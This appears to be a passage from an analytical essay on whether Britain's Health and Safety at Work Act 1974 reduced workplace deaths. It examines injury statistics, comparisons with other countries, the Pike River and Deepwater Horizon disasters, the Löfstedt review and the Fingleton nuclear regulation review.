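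Spence then needed an estimate of what would have happened without the Act. One of his comparisons was with the decade before it. Between 1961 and 1970, deaths fell by 3.5% a year. If the rate had kept falling at that speed for another 45 years, the total fall would have been

1 − (1 − 0.035)⁴⁵ ≈ 80%

So the old trend could have produced most of the improvement without the Act, but the remaining difference still matters. The rate fell by 88%, to 12% of its original level. An 80% fall on the old trend would have left it at 20%, which is about two-thirds higher. Worker deaths averaged 142 a year in the three years to 2018/19, according to HSE's *Work-related fatal injuries in Great Britain, 2025* (2025), so a rate two-thirds higher would have meant about 95 more deaths a year.

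However, this estimate is very sensitive to the starting trend. Spence also says that deaths fell by around a third over the 1960s. Measured simply from 1961 to 1970, that is about 4.4% a year. Over 45 years, that trend would have cut the rate by 87%, leaving almost none of the fall to attribute to the Act. At 2.5% a year, the fall would have been only 68%. Several inspectorates collected the figures for the 1960s, with different levels of under-reporting, and ten years of such data are not enough to show which trend is right.

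The old trend might not have continued without the Act. Firms tend to make the cheapest improvements first, and the Robens Committee feared that safety had already stopped improving. If it was right, the Act achieved much more than the calculation suggests. But the old system would have changed without the Act too, since officials had been working on new safety legislation since 1967. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the Act saved lives.

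It is unclear how much of the early fall in deaths was due to the Act. A minister told Parliament that deaths in the sectors then covered fell from 763 in 1973 to 639 in 1974 and 569 in 1976 (Hansard, 1978). Nearly two-thirds of that drop came before the general duties took effect in April 1975. A recession also began in 1974, and injury rates tend to fall in recessions because firms hire fewer inexperienced workers.

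The longer series gives more support to the view that the Act reduced deaths. Deaths of employees fell from 651 in 1974 to 440 in 1980, about 6% a year, faster than in the 1960s. Inspectors were using their new power to stop dangerous work during this period, so an early effect is plausible. But with the Act still in force, deaths fell only from 495 in 1981 to 471 in 1985.

Progress slowed again around 2010. Spence describes the fatal injury rate since then as broadly flat. HSE did too until July 2026, when it updated its statistical model and concluded that the rate was still falling, but more slowly. The Act's general duties stayed the same throughout, so they cannot by themselves explain why deaths fell quickly in some periods and hardly at all in others. The slowdown must have had some other cause, such as weaker enforcement or a shortage of easy improvements, though the Act could still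 be helping to keep the rate low.

Spence judged that the improvement in safety was due "in part" to the Act and HSE, especially for non-fatal injuries. He relied particularly on comparisons with other countries, although fatal injury rates fell about as fast in most of the countries he examined.

His case on non-fatal injuries is weaker than it looks. These injuries rose by 1.2% a year in the 1960s and fell by 4.0% a year from 1986/87, but part of the earlier rise probably came from better reporting. The later series also begins more than eleven years after the general duties took effect, so the comparison leaves out the Act's early years.

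HSE's fortieth-anniversary figures showed reported injuries falling by 77% since 1974, from 336,701 to 78,222. Part of that fall came from a change in the reporting rules. Since 2012, employers have not had to report most injuries that keep someone off work for four to seven days.

### Safer jobs, or fewer dangerous ones?

A country's injury rate can fall without any job becoming safer if people move out of dangerous work. In the late 1960s, about 150 people a year died in British mines and quarries, roughly as many as died each year in all British workplaces in the late 2010s.

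*Trends and context to rates of workplace injury* (Davies and Jones, 2005), a University of Warwick study for HSE, estimated how much changes in the mix of jobs had reduced non-fatal injuries. It took the injury rate for each of 49 occupations in 2002/03, the first year with detailed figures, and applied those rates to the mix of jobs in every year back to 1986. This showed how the overall rate would have changed if each occupation had always been as risky as it was in 2002/03.

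On that assumption, major injuries and injuries that kept people off work for more than three days should each have fallen by about 20%. For major injuries, that meant a fall from a quarterly rate of 84 per 100,000 employees to 67. Both rates actually fell by about a third. Davies and Jones attribute roughly half of the improvement to the change in occupations, whereas Spence, using the same study, attributes about 60% to it. The figures differ because Spence divides the expected fall by the actual one, while Davies and Jones compare how far the expected and actual rates for 1986 exceeded the rate in 2003.

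The rest of the fall was not necessarily due to better safety. More people were working part-time, for example, which gave them less time in which to get hurt. In a separate analysis of survey data from 1993 to 2004, Davies and Jones allowed for many such changes. They found no industry where injuries had fallen by more than the changes in its workers and jobs would predict. This counts against the view that the Act was making each job steadily safer in those years, though it doesn't rule out large gains before 1993.

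The Act may also have caused some of the change in occupations. If the law makes a dangerous manual job more expensive, the employer has another reason to replace it with a machine. The Warwick method would count the lost job as economic change, even if safety law had helped cause it.

The same half or 60% may not apply to deaths, because the study did not cover fatal injuries or the years from 1974 to 1986, and deaths are concentrated in a few kinds of work. In 1974 a coal miner was about four times as likely as a factory worker to die in an accident.

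The figures in Hansard and Spence allow a rough calculation for deaths. The last column of this table shows how many people would have died if each sector's share of employment had changed as it did, but the risk in each sector and the total number of workers had stayed the same.

| Sector | Deaths in 1974 | Share of jobs, 1974 | Share of jobs, 2016 | Deaths at 1974 risk with 2016 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
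| Farming, mining and quarrying | 99 | 3.4% | 1.3% | 38 |
| Manufacturing | 254 | 26.9% | 7.6% | 72 |
| Construction | 166 | 7.4% | 6.5% | 146 |
| Everything else | 120 | 62.3% | 84.6% | 163 |
| Total | 639 | 100% | 100% | 419 |

On its own, the shift between sectors would have cut deaths by about a third, much less than a fall of 88%, which would have cut them to about 77. Most of the improvement must therefore have happened within these broad sectors. Construction is the clearest case. Its share of jobs hardly changed, but its death rate fell from 16 per 100,000 employees in 1974 to about 2 per 100,000 workers in recent years.

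This is evidence against the idea that Britain became safer simply by closing its mines and factories. It is much weaker evidence that the Act reduced deaths, because the calculation doesn't account for changes in the mix of jobs within each sector. A manufacturer that replaces press operators with designers will have fewer deaths even if its presses are no safer.

Farming has improved much less than construction under the same general duty. Its death rate was 10.9 per 100,000 employees in 1974. In 2025/26, according to HSE (2026), it was 8.09 per 100,000 workers in farming, forestry and fishing. The newer figure covers more kinds of work and includes the self-employed, who are more likely to die in accidents, so the real improvement was probably larger. Even so, a general duty has not been enough to make farms as safe as other workplaces.

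### Other causes, and other parts of the Act

Better emergency medicine can save workers who would once have died of their injuries, which lowers the death rate even if just as many people fall off roofs. Automation has taken people away from some dangerous machinery altogether. Both would probably have happened under any safety law.

European law also matters, because many British regulations made since the 1980s implement European directives. Britain would have had to adopt similar rules even without the 1974 Act, although the Act gave ministers a convenient way to do so. Employers also had a financial reason to prevent accidents, since injured workers could sue for negligence before and after 1974.

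The decline of unions, by contrast, probably slowed the fall in deaths. The Act's system of safety representatives depended on unions, and union membership has fallen sharply since the 1970s. If unions make workplaces safer, something else must have more than made up for their decline.

These influences overlapped for decades, so they are very hard to separate. Hill (2023) also attributes the long decline to several factors in her doctoral thesis on fatal accidents, *The Industrial Fatality in Post-Robens Britain, 1974*. She notes that by the 2000s British workers were a tenth as likely to die at work as in the 1950s, but this comparison begins two decades before the Act.

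If the Act did reduce deaths, the reduction may have come from changes other than goal-setting. Parliament also created a single main regulator, strengthened inspectors' powers and protected millions of people whom earlier safety law had left out. A government could do all of this and still write detailed rules about machine guards. Britain kept much of its older, detailed law in force for years after 1974, so the early fall in deaths happened under both kinds of law, and the national figures cannot separate their effects.

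### What a count of accidents misses

HSE estimates that about 13,000 people a year die from lung disease and cancer caused by past exposure at work, mostly to chemicals and dust, roughly a hundred times the number who die in workplace accidents. Asbestos causes around 5,000 of the disease deaths, according to HSE's *Asbestos-related disease statistics in Great Britain, 2026* (2026).

Mesothelioma is the best-documented of these diseases and killed 2,146 people in Great Britain in 2024. It typically takes at least 30 years to develop, according to HSE's *Mesothelioma statistics for Great Britain, 2026* (2026), so most of today's deaths result from the heavy industrial use of asbestos between 1950 and 1980. In the 2010s, mesothelioma killed about ten times as many people each year as in the early 1970s.

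British workplaces would seem far more dangerous after 1974 if judged only by mesothelioma, and far safer if judged only by accidents. Neither measure alone shows how well the Act has controlled slow diseases. Spence deliberately left these diseases out because any effect of the Act on them would take too long to appear.

Mesothelioma death rates have been falling for some time among people under 75, and those now under 65 mostly started work when asbestos controls were becoming much tighter. But Britain had specific asbestos regulations as well as the general duty, and their combined effect took decades to become visible.

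Surveys of workers' health give quicker results, but the results are mixed. Spence found that self-reported work-related illness fell by 28% between 1990 and 2019/20, while stress, depression and anxiety rose by 131%. Some of that rise may have occurred because workers became more willing to report these problems. He did not think the evidence was enough to judge the Act's overall effect on health.

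The accident figures are also a poor guide to rare disasters. Falls from a height, moving vehicles and moving objects cause about 60% of worker deaths, and employers have known about all three for generations. A firm can get much better at securing ladders without learning anything about whether its storage tanks might explode. Nobody died in the Buncefield explosion in 2005/06, so it added nothing to that year's total of 217 deaths.

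For major hazards, Spence recommends counting warning events such as offshore oil and gas leaks, since even decades without a disaster prove little.

Harm from a new technology may go unnoticed in these figures for even longer. At first, too few people work with the technology to affect a national total, and the count of accidents will never include any disease it causes. The count excludes the British worker who died of silicosis after cutting engineered stone, and it would also exclude anyone who became ill from inhaling nanotubes.

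## Do countries with goal-setting law have safer workplaces?

Another way to judge the 1974 Act is to compare Britain with countries that chose a different kind of law, usually the United States. The US Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 also contains a general duty, but it covers only recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm, and OSHA relies mostly on detailed standards such as the one on fan blades. British workers are much less likely than Americans to die in an accident at work. However, some countries with other kinds of law have death rates about as low as Britain's, and some with laws like Britain's have much higher rates.

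### Britain and the United States

*Occupational Fatality Risks in the United States and the United Kingdom* (Mendeloff and Staetsky, 2014) compares an American census of work deaths, which draws on about 20 kinds of record, with the deaths that British employers report to HSE. It excludes most transport accidents from the American figures because the British figures omit them, and deaths from violence to focus on more traditional kinds of accident. These exclusions cut the American total for 2007 from 5,657 to 3,121.

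On this basis, the British death rate in 2010 was about a third of the American rate overall and about a quarter in construction. The gap had grown since the early 1990s, when the American rate was just over twice the British one overall (in 1993) and about 50% higher in construction. If American building sites had become as safe as British ones, more than 300 fewer workers would have died each year.

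Poor data probably don't explain a gap this large. Differences in working hours were small, and in 2010 manufacturing and construction each employed the same share of workers in Britain as in the United States. Nobody has thoroughly checked how many deaths British employers fail to report, but HSE would have to be missing two of every three deaths for Britain's true rate to match the American one.

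Mendeloff and Staetsky list several possible causes of the gap, including HSE's enforcement, lawsuits against employers, lower staff turnover and workers who take fewer risks, but do not attribute it to any one of them. Lawrence Waterman, former safety director for the London Olympics site, told them that Britain had better rules on preventing falls and a more stable building workforce. If he was right about the rules, part of the British advantage came from specific regulations on one hazard.

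The timing also makes it hard to explain the widening gap by the difference between the Acts. Both Acts were already about twenty years old in the early 1990s, when the two countries' construction death rates were still fairly close, and the gap grew much wider after that. Other European countries also pulled ahead of the United States. In an earlier study that Mendeloff and Staetsky cite, the construction death rate in 15 EU countries was 8% below the American rate in 1995 and almost 30% below it by 1998.

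One piece of evidence does favour the British approach. In a 2009 survey of European firms, British managers were the second most likely, after the Swedes, to say that safety came up regularly at high-level meetings, and the second least likely, after the Danes, to pay a contractor to write their risk assessments. The Robens Committee had hoped for this kind of attention from management, and countries with more of it tended to have fewer deaths. But managers may overstate their attention to safety, and HSE's *Comparisons with other countries* warns that cultural perceptions can influence such surveys.

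### Britain and 35 other countries

HSE's *Comparisons of work-related fatal injuries between Great Britain and other countries* (2026) compares Britain with each of 35 countries, using a statistical model that adjusts for the size of the workforce and how it is divided among five broad industries. HSE added deaths of British workers in road accidents, which its usual count leaves out.

It estimates that from 2012 to 2023 the American death rate was 4.4 times the British rate, New Zealand's was 3.2 times and Australia's was 1.8 times. From 2014 to 2023 the French rate was 2.7 times Britain's, and the Swedish rate was too close to Britain's to tell apart. Only the Netherlands had a clearly lower rate than Britain, by about 41%, although the model fitted the Dutch figures poorly.

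The American figure may be too high, because it includes some suicides, violent incidents and travel accidents that the British figures exclude. HSE describes its results as estimates and warns against using them to rank the other countries against each other. Unadjusted figures can be far more misleading. Klaff (2004), in *Evaluating Work*, gives 2002 death rates of 7.2 per 100,000 workers in Canada and 4.0 in the United States, but the Canadian count includes deaths from occupational disease.

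HSE's model also leaves out differences in regulation, which HSE suggests adding in future. The results therefore show how Britain compares with each country, but not whether British law explains the difference. New Zealand and Australia both have laws based on the Robens approach, but this has not been enough to bring their rates down to Britain's.

Germany is missing from the comparison because its employment data for 2020 were incomplete. The omission matters because Germany was as safe as Britain in earlier figures. Spence reports that in 2018, after adjustment for each country's mix of industries, 0.55 German workers per 100,000 died in accidents, compared with 0.61 in the UK and 1.17 across the EU. German employers must follow both state law and binding rules written by their industries' accident insurers, which employ their own inspectors. A country with many more detailed rules than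 Britain can evidently match its safety record.

### Have deaths fallen faster in Britain?

Countries define a work-related death differently, but if each keeps its own definition, its trend may still be comparable with Britain's. Spence calculated the average yearly change in fatal injury rates for the large industrial countries with at least 25 years of fairly consistent data:

| Country | Period | Average change per year |
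|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | 1974 to 2019/20 | −4.8% |
| Poland | 1975 to 2015 | −4.7% |
| Canada | 1985 to 2018 | −4.6% |
| Spain | 1980 to 2019 | −4.5% |
| France | 1974 to 2015 | −4.4% |
| Japan | 1979 to 2020 | −4.2% |
| Germany | 1990 to 2015 | −7.2% |
| United States | 1992 to 2018 | −1.1% |

Britain did only slightly better than most of these countries. Poland almost matched it over a period that spanned the collapse of communism and entry into the EU. Germany's figure starts in the year of reunification, just before many old East German factories closed, so it may be weak evidence of how well German safety law works.

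Britain looks exceptional only in comparison with the United States, and the American figure depends partly on what is counted. The difference is still large under Mendeloff and Staetsky's narrower definition. They found that between 1993 and 2010 the American rate fell by 31%, or about 2.2% a year, while the British rate fell by half, or about 4.0% a year.

These countries are also a poor control group. Spence assumed that none of them had a regime like Britain's, and did not examine their laws. In 1989 the European Community adopted the Framework Directive, which required member states to make employers assess the risks at work and act on them. Member states took most of the following decade to implement it. Since then, anyone comparing Britain with France has been comparing two countries with general duties. If such duties save lives, they may have done so in both, and the comparison would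 not show it.

Britain's lead over its neighbours is older than the directive. According to Hansard, a minister told MPs that a 1991 HSE study had found much lower rates of fatal injury in Britain than in Italy, France and Spain, except in farming. At least some of that lead probably existed before the 1974 Act, because the Robens Committee's tables showed Britain already comparing well with other countries in the 1960s, although the committee did not trust the figures enough to rely on them.

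The directive also did not give Europe as a whole a safety record like Britain's. *Comparing fatal work injuries in the United States and the European Union* (Wiatrowski and Janocha, 2014) puts the 2010 death rate for private-sector employees in the main industries at 2.8 per 100,000 in the EU and 3.1 in the United States. Both figures include most road deaths, and Wiatrowski and Janocha warn against using them to judge which is safer. Still, every EU country imposed a general duty to assess risk by then, and the EU average was only slightly below the American rate.

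### How much depends on enforcement?

Countries differ in how they enforce safety law as well as in how they write it. Kelman (1981) argued in *Regulating America, Regulating Sweden* that American and Swedish regulators had made similarly protective rules, though others dispute this. American inspectors issued citations and fines for violations they found on a first visit, whereas Swedish inspectors relied mainly on advice and instructions.

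Swedish workers had more power than British or American ones, so Sweden is weak evidence that a country can do without penalties. Kleinman (1984), in *Occupational Health and Safety*, describes the Swedish Act as a "frame law", with employers and unions settling the details by collective bargaining. Swedish safety delegates could also halt dangerous work until an inspector arrived, which British safety representatives cannot do. A government that copied only Sweden's friendly inspectors would leave out much of what put pressure on employers.

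Enforcement can also vary under a single set of rules. Some American states enforce workplace safety law themselves, and OSHA enforces it in the rest. Morantz's *Has Devolution Injured American Workers?* found that state inspectors typically cited fewer violations on building sites than federal inspectors did and collected lower fines for each violation. Inspections were rare. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, estimated in 1995 that a typical American worker would see an OSHA inspector once every 75 years.

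California's workplace safety regulator chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection at random, which allowed an unusually good test of whether inspections make workplaces safer. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. The inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries, and their injury costs were 26% lower. The study found no sign that inspections reduced jobs or sales. Because all these employers were under the same law, this is strong evidence that inspection affects safety separately from the form of the rules.

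Inspections do not explain the whole gap between the American and British death rates. If inspecting every American workplace cut deaths by 9.4%, the same percentage by which inspections cut injuries, an American death rate three times Britain's would fall only to 2.7 times Britain's.

Penalties also seem to be important. *A systematic literature review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety regulatory enforcement* (Tompa, Kalcevich, Foley et al., 2016) found strong evidence that inspections with penalties reduce injuries, and moderate evidence that inspections without penalties have no effect. An earlier review, *Occupational safety and health enforcement tools for preventing occupational diseases and injuries* (Mischke, Verbeek, Job et al., 2013), concluded more cautiously that inspections reduce injuries in the long term, but by an uncertain amount.

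Much of this research comes from North America, where inspectors mostly enforce specific rules, so penalties might work differently under a general duty. But it supports the British unions that wanted more prosecutions in the early 1970s, and it counts against the Robens Committee's view that prosecution did little good.

### New Zealand had the law without the regulator

New Zealand adopted the Robens approach in its Health and Safety in Employment Act 1992, which required employers to take "all practicable steps" to keep workers safe. The Act replaced much of the older, detailed law, including rules for mines. The duty needed regulations and codes to explain what it meant for particular industries, but officials never produced many of those needed for coal mining. The specialist mines inspectorate became part of the Department of Labour and shrank, and by 2010 it had two inspectors for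 the whole country.

On 19 November 2010, methane exploded in the Pike River coal mine and killed 29 men. The Royal Commission that investigated found that in the 48 days before the explosion, workers had reported methane at explosive levels 21 times, and at lower but still dangerous levels another 27 times. The company was short of money and had started producing coal before its ventilation and gas drainage were ready. The only exit besides the main entrance was a ladder up a ventilation shaft about 100 metres high. An inspector had questioned whether this was good enough, but did not stop the work.

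The general duty covered all of this. The Commission concluded that the Department of Labour lacked the capacity to check whether the company was complying and had assumed that it was, despite ample evidence that it wasn't. It recommended a separate safety regulator. In 2013, an official taskforce concluded that New Zealand had never fully implemented the Robens model.

That is a fair defence of the model, which always included codes and a strong inspectorate. But one weakness of the model is that a government can repeal detailed rules, postpone the codes and still say that the law covers every workplace, and the gap may go unnoticed until there is a disaster. If the old rules had stayed in force, two inspectors would still have struggled to enforce them, but they would have had a much clearer basis for closing the mine.

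New Zealand set up a new regulator, WorkSafe, in 2013 and made much more specific regulations for mines. It then replaced the 1992 Act with the Health and Safety at Work Act 2015, which it based on Australia's model law. New Zealand therefore kept goal-setting law but gave it more support. In HSE's model, New Zealand's death rate fell by about 2.6% a year between 2012 and 2023, which was not detectably faster than Britain's. But the model fits a single trend to the whole period, so it could miss an improvement after the new Act took effect in 2016.

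In 2025 New Zealand's government announced further changes. Small, low-risk firms would have to manage only critical risks, and a firm that followed an approved code would count as complying with its duty. WorkSafe would shift its emphasis from enforcement towards advice. The change to codes would give firms more certainty than British law does, but would also make an out-of-date code more dangerous. The shift towards advice is hard to justify from the research on penalties.

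### Offshore oil after Deepwater Horizon

Offshore oil allows a closer comparison, because many of the same companies drill in American, British and Norwegian waters. On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people. The US National Commission on the disaster reported in *Deep Water* (2011) that between 2004 and 2009 offshore workers were more than four times as likely to die, per hour worked, in American waters as in European ones.

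The American rules were mostly prescriptive, but federal regulations did not require a key test of the well or explain how to interpret it. Before leaving the well, the crew lowered the pressure inside it to see whether the cement at the bottom would keep oil and gas out. The readings were abnormal, but the crew decided that the test had succeeded. The Robens Committee would have recognised this gap in the rules, since drilling had moved into much deeper water faster than officials had updated them.

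Britain and Norway both use goal-setting law offshore, but neither relies on a general duty alone. A British operator needs HSE to accept its safety case. Norwegian operators must instead obtain consent before important stages of their work, and unions play a large part in developing the rules. Norway's regulator also publishes a yearly survey of warning signs such as gas leaks.

The regulators also differed. The American agency that regulated safety also collected the government's oil and gas revenue, so it had a reason to keep production going. Britain had moved offshore safety out of its energy department after Piper Alpha, and Norway created a separate safety regulator in 2004. The lower European death rate might therefore be due to goal-setting, to permissioning or to regulators with fewer conflicts of interest. Differences between the oilfields could also explain some of it, since the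 Gulf had thousands of platforms, many of them small and old.

European waters also had near misses. Four months before Deepwater Horizon, another rig owned by the same contractor, Transocean, narrowly avoided a similar blowout in the British North Sea. The National Commission found that the lessons had not reached the crew in the Gulf. A month after the disaster, the Norwegian company Statoil lost control of a well at its Gullfaks field, and Norway's regulator concluded that only chance had prevented a major accident.

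The National Commission wanted American operators to make a safety case for each well and rig, as British operators did, and it also wanted stronger prescriptive rules. The United States partly adopted both ideas. It split up the old agency and required operators to have a system for identifying and managing hazards, but it did not make them get a full safety case accepted before starting work. It also wrote more detailed rules, including one requiring the pressure test that the Deepwater Horizon crew had misread.

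## What did official reviews of the British framework conclude?

Official reviews have repeatedly endorsed the 1974 Act's general approach and blamed most of its problems on how people apply it. In 1994 the Health and Safety Commission supported the Act's basic principles but proposed removing 100 of the 367 sets of regulations then in force. In 2010 Lord Young, a former Conservative cabinet minister, called the Act an effective framework but complained that employers were applying rules for hazardous work to every occupation, according to History of OSH's *Government Reviews*.

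The most thorough of these reviews came a year later. Chris Grayling, the employment minister, asked Ragnar Löfstedt, a professor of risk management at King's College London, to look for ways to reduce the burden on business without losing the progress in safety. Grayling announced the results to Parliament in *Written Statements* (2011). The political climate was hostile to regulation. *The Changing Legitimacy of Health and Safety, 1960-2015* records that, weeks after the review was published, the prime minister, David Cameron, made a New Year's resolution to "kill off the health and safety culture for good".

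### Why Löfstedt kept the framework

In *Reclaiming health and safety for all*, Löfstedt (2011) nevertheless found "no case for radically altering" the law. He had received more than 250 written responses, held over 30 meetings and accompanied inspectors to workplaces including construction sites and a gas terminal. The vast majority of employers and employers' organisations who responded thought the regulations were broadly fit for purpose. Their support carries some weight because he had asked them for examples of burdensome rules.

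Löfstedt found few robust studies of what the regulations achieved. In one survey, almost 70% of businesses named legal obligations among their main reasons for managing safety. That suggests the law influences employers, but not that a general duty influences them more than detailed rules would. Löfstedt also had limited room to propose radical changes, because 41 of the 65 new health and safety regulations between 1997 and 2009 came from European law, which Britain could not repeal on its own.

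Löfstedt thought the main problem was how people interpreted and applied the rules. No regulation required offices to test their kettles every year, for example, but many paid for annual tests. HSE later estimated that offices might be wasting £30 million a year on this. Consultants recommended unnecessary paperwork, and some insurers would not contest an injury claim if any of it was missing. Employers worried much more about these claims than about prosecution. There were over 78,000 claims in 2009/10, compared with around 1,000 prosecutions a year.

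One of his examples compares the two kinds of rule. Construction firms used to have a general duty to prevent falls, plus a rule requiring specific types of equipment for work at two metres or higher. In 2005 new regulations dropped the two-metre rule and required employers to manage the risk of falling from any height. This made sense because falls from below two metres caused 2,949 major injuries in 2010/11, while higher falls caused 475. Many employers responded by providing safer equipment, but the broader duty left people less sure what they had to do. Very few managers understood what the new regulations required, and some people thought they might apply to someone on the bottom rung of a stepladder.

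### What he recommended and what changed

Löfstedt proposed exempting from health and safety law about a million self-employed people whose work poses no potential risk to others. He admitted that the law probably did not burden them much, and hoped mainly to improve the law's reputation. He also proposed merging the regulations for particular industries, such as mining and explosives, which would cut the number of regulations by about 35% without reducing protection. He wanted HSE to review all 53 Approved Codes of Practice, some of which were out of date or too technical for small firms.

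His other main target was strict liability, which makes an employer pay compensation even if it took every reasonable precaution. A postman named Stark was thrown over his handlebars when an undetectable defect made his brake snap. The Post Office still had to compensate him, because the regulations required it to keep equipment in good repair and did not add "so far as is reasonably practicable". Löfstedt wanted ministers either to add those words to such rules where strict liability was not absolutely necessary or to stop people suing under them.

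Löfstedt (2013) was broadly satisfied in his progress report, *Reclaiming health and safety for all*. HSE had agreed to revise or merge twelve codes by the end of that year. It had also published research which found that merging the core regulations for all businesses could be costly and confusing, but it had not yet reported to ministers on what to do about them. The industry-by-industry mergers later produced the 2014 Regulations on genetically modified organisms. Parliament enacted the exemption for the self-employed in the Deregulation Act 2015. On liability, Parliament went further than Löfstedt had proposed. Under the Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013, injured workers generally have to prove negligence and can no longer sue for a breach of health and safety regulations, even if those regulations impose strict liability.

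Ministers also agreed to abolish a compulsory register of tower cranes, which HSE had set up after several accidents, some fatal. The register would have cost industry only about £203,000 over ten years, but HSE had expected it to reassure the public rather than prevent injuries. Notification was more useful for chemical plants and genetic engineering, where the authorities did not know who was doing what, or how dangerous it was.

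### What the review did not examine

Löfstedt said very little about new technology. He cited nanotechnology and new energy technologies as cases where HSE had not turned first to regulation, and he thought codes of practice could cope with innovation without lowering standards. But he offered no evidence on whether employers were controlling the risks of nanomaterials, and the results of HSE's visits to university laboratories came out only in 2013. The review therefore gives little support to the claim that a general duty works for unfamiliar hazards.

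His terms of reference also excluded new duties, so he did not consider proposals such as an explicit safety duty on company directors. The TUC complained that he had not discussed how to improve Britain's safety record, according to HSM's *Taking a fresh look at health & safety*. Because he was looking only for rules to remove or simplify, he was unlikely to find that the law protects people too little.

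### Does the framework protect too little?

Löfstedt recommended one major change to enforcement, that HSE should direct councils' inspection work so that inspectors would go where the risks were greatest. Councils inspected shops, offices and other mostly lower-risk premises, and made about 196,000 visits a year. HSE, which was responsible for factories, farms and building sites, made about 33,000 visits that were not a response to an accident or complaint. The government said it accepted his recommendations, but Brightmine's *Review of Löfstedt report on health and safety regulation* found that it did not always accept the detail, particularly on enforcement. Instead of directing the councils' work, HSE drafted a code for them, which Löfstedt thought was a step in the right direction.

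Meanwhile, councils were inspecting far less. HSE projected that they would make 16,400 unannounced proactive inspections in 2012/13, 86% fewer than in 2009/10, which implies about 117,000 in the earlier year. Councils were responsible for more than a million workplaces, so the average gap between inspections would have grown from about nine years to about sixty. HSE based the projection on voluntary mid-year returns from councils. The average exaggerates the loss of protection if the premises councils stopped visiting were mainly the safest ones, as ministers intended. HSE's prosecutions had already fallen from just under 2,000 in 2001/02 to 1,090 in 2008/09, before these cuts.

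Such cuts may do more damage under goal-setting law than under detailed rules. Löfstedt cited evidence that enforcement is especially helpful when regulations are broad and leave room for discretion. An inspector who visits a small firm can tell the owner what the duty means for that workshop, which the owner might otherwise never find out.

Steve Tombs and David Whyte, who had criticised the Robens model for depending on cooperation, see the decline in enforcement as political. *The Changing Legitimacy of Health and Safety* cites them in describing a growing rejection of regulation since the late 1970s, while the state's capacity to regulate shrank. In *The Löfstedt review of health and safety* (2012), Tombs and two other specialists critically evaluated the review.

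A recent book, *Work and Health: 50 Years of Regulatory Failure*, extends the criticism to the framework itself. Brodie (2025), reviewing the book in the Industrial Law Journal, quotes its claim that British regulation "continues to fail to address the needs of workers". The book attributes this to the state's unwillingness to protect them adequately, and also examines how low pay affects health. Brodie finds the argument convincing and thinks it would be remarkable if a fifty-year-old system did not need reform. But if the state is unwilling to enforce the law, rewriting the general duty would not by itself protect workers.

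### Does the duty demand too much of nuclear reactors?

The nuclear industry has the opposite complaint. In 2025 the government appointed a taskforce under John Fingleton, an economist and former head of the Office of Fair Trading, to find ways of building reactors and defence projects faster without making them less safe. In *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, Fingleton (2025) called Britain the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects. He blamed this partly on how operators and regulators apply ALARP, saying they concentrate on "as low as" and neglect "reasonably practicable".

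Nuclear sites need a licence as well as having to meet the general duty, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) examines an operator's safety case in detail. ONR also publishes numerical targets. To derive its target for the radiation that people outside a site receive in normal operation, it starts from a risk of death of one in a million a year, which HSE regards as broadly acceptable. It then assumes that each sievert of radiation adds 5% to a person's chance of dying from cancer, however small the dose. The target is therefore

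0.000001 ÷ 0.05 = 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 millisieverts a year

The legal limit is 1 millisievert. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 a year, almost all from natural sources and medical procedures, and a transatlantic flight adds about 0.08.

Once an operator meets the target, ONR's inspectors will not normally press it to reduce risk further, but the operator must still do so if it is reasonably practicable. Defenders of the targets say they are only a guide to when inspectors should stop pressing. Fingleton replies that inspectors and operators both treat them as standards to meet. Some of the targets became stricter in 2006 because average doses in the industry had fallen, although estimates of the risk had hardly changed. Relevant good practice can become stricter in the same way, because regulators may expect an expensive precaution used at one reactor to be used at the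 next.

Hitachi-GE had this problem with its proposed Advanced Boiling Water Reactor. The design stored used fuel in a pool on an upper deck, as is standard for such reactors. Some inspectors objected because operators at Sizewell B, a different type of reactor, were not supposed to lift fuel more than 30 centimetres. One alternative was a ramp that needed a structure 230 metres long. ONR eventually accepted the original design, but only after a long and expensive argument.

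The same project added expensive air filters that reduced the radiation dose by one ten-thousandth of the legal limit. If Fingleton means the limit for the public, then even someone who received the full benefit would avoid a yearly risk of

0.0001 millisieverts × 0.005% per millisievert = 1 in 200 million

At £2 million for each death averted, that is worth a penny a year per person. The filters would be very hard to justify on this basis unless they also helped in an accident, a possibility Fingleton does not discuss. He does not give their price either. He left out references to the evidence behind his case studies so people would speak openly, which makes the studies difficult to check.

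In another case, the Atomic Weapons Establishment saved about £94 million and nine months by persuading regulators to accept less demanding earthquake protection for a new building. ALARP can therefore allow a cheaper design if the operator is willing to argue for it. Fingleton found that operators often add a precaution because they expect that to be easier than defending their original plan. Many operators are near-monopolies with little financial reason to resist, and some newcomers fear that arguing will damage their reputation with the regulator.

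His more fundamental criticism is that the duty requires an operator to reduce the risks it controls, but nobody has to count the harm from building fewer reactors. He estimates that one reactor at Hinkley Point C could avoid 4.8 million tonnes of carbon a year by replacing gas. Löfstedt had raised a similar problem about the railways, where speed restrictions after the Hatfield crash led more commuters to drive, which is more dangerous. Both examples show that strict control of one hazard can increase another, though neither shows that regulators should have accepted a particular risk.

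### Would a different test help?

Fingleton wants the government to decide what level of nuclear risk is tolerable, and to direct ONR to treat risks below a certain level as ALARP unless there are strong reasons not to. He also wants new regulations under the 1974 Act to replace the test of gross disproportion with one of proportionality. The new test would consider the hazard, the number of people at risk, the cost, and whether a precaution might prevent a desirable activity.

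Abolishing gross disproportion might make little difference to how operators treat the tiny risks in his examples. He says nuclear operators must take a precaution at the highest risk ONR will tolerate unless it costs ten times its benefit, but at the target level they already need to take it only if its benefit justifies its cost. A proper calculation under the current test would probably have ruled out the filters. His finding that operators seldom use cost-benefit analysis better explains such decisions.

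The government accepted all 47 recommendations in principle. In November 2025 it published nine principles for applying ALARP and the equivalent environmental test, according to Burges Salmon's *Unlocking the future* (2025). Its full response followed in 2026. NEI Magazine's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation* reports that the government is giving each nuclear project a single lead regulator immediately and expects to complete all the reforms by the end of 2027.

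Adelard, a firm of safety specialists, replied to the taskforce's interim report in *Nuclear regulations in transition*. It suggested that building a series of reactors to one design, and licensing that design once, would be a more realistic early gain than reforming ALARP. This could save money without making any reactor less safe.

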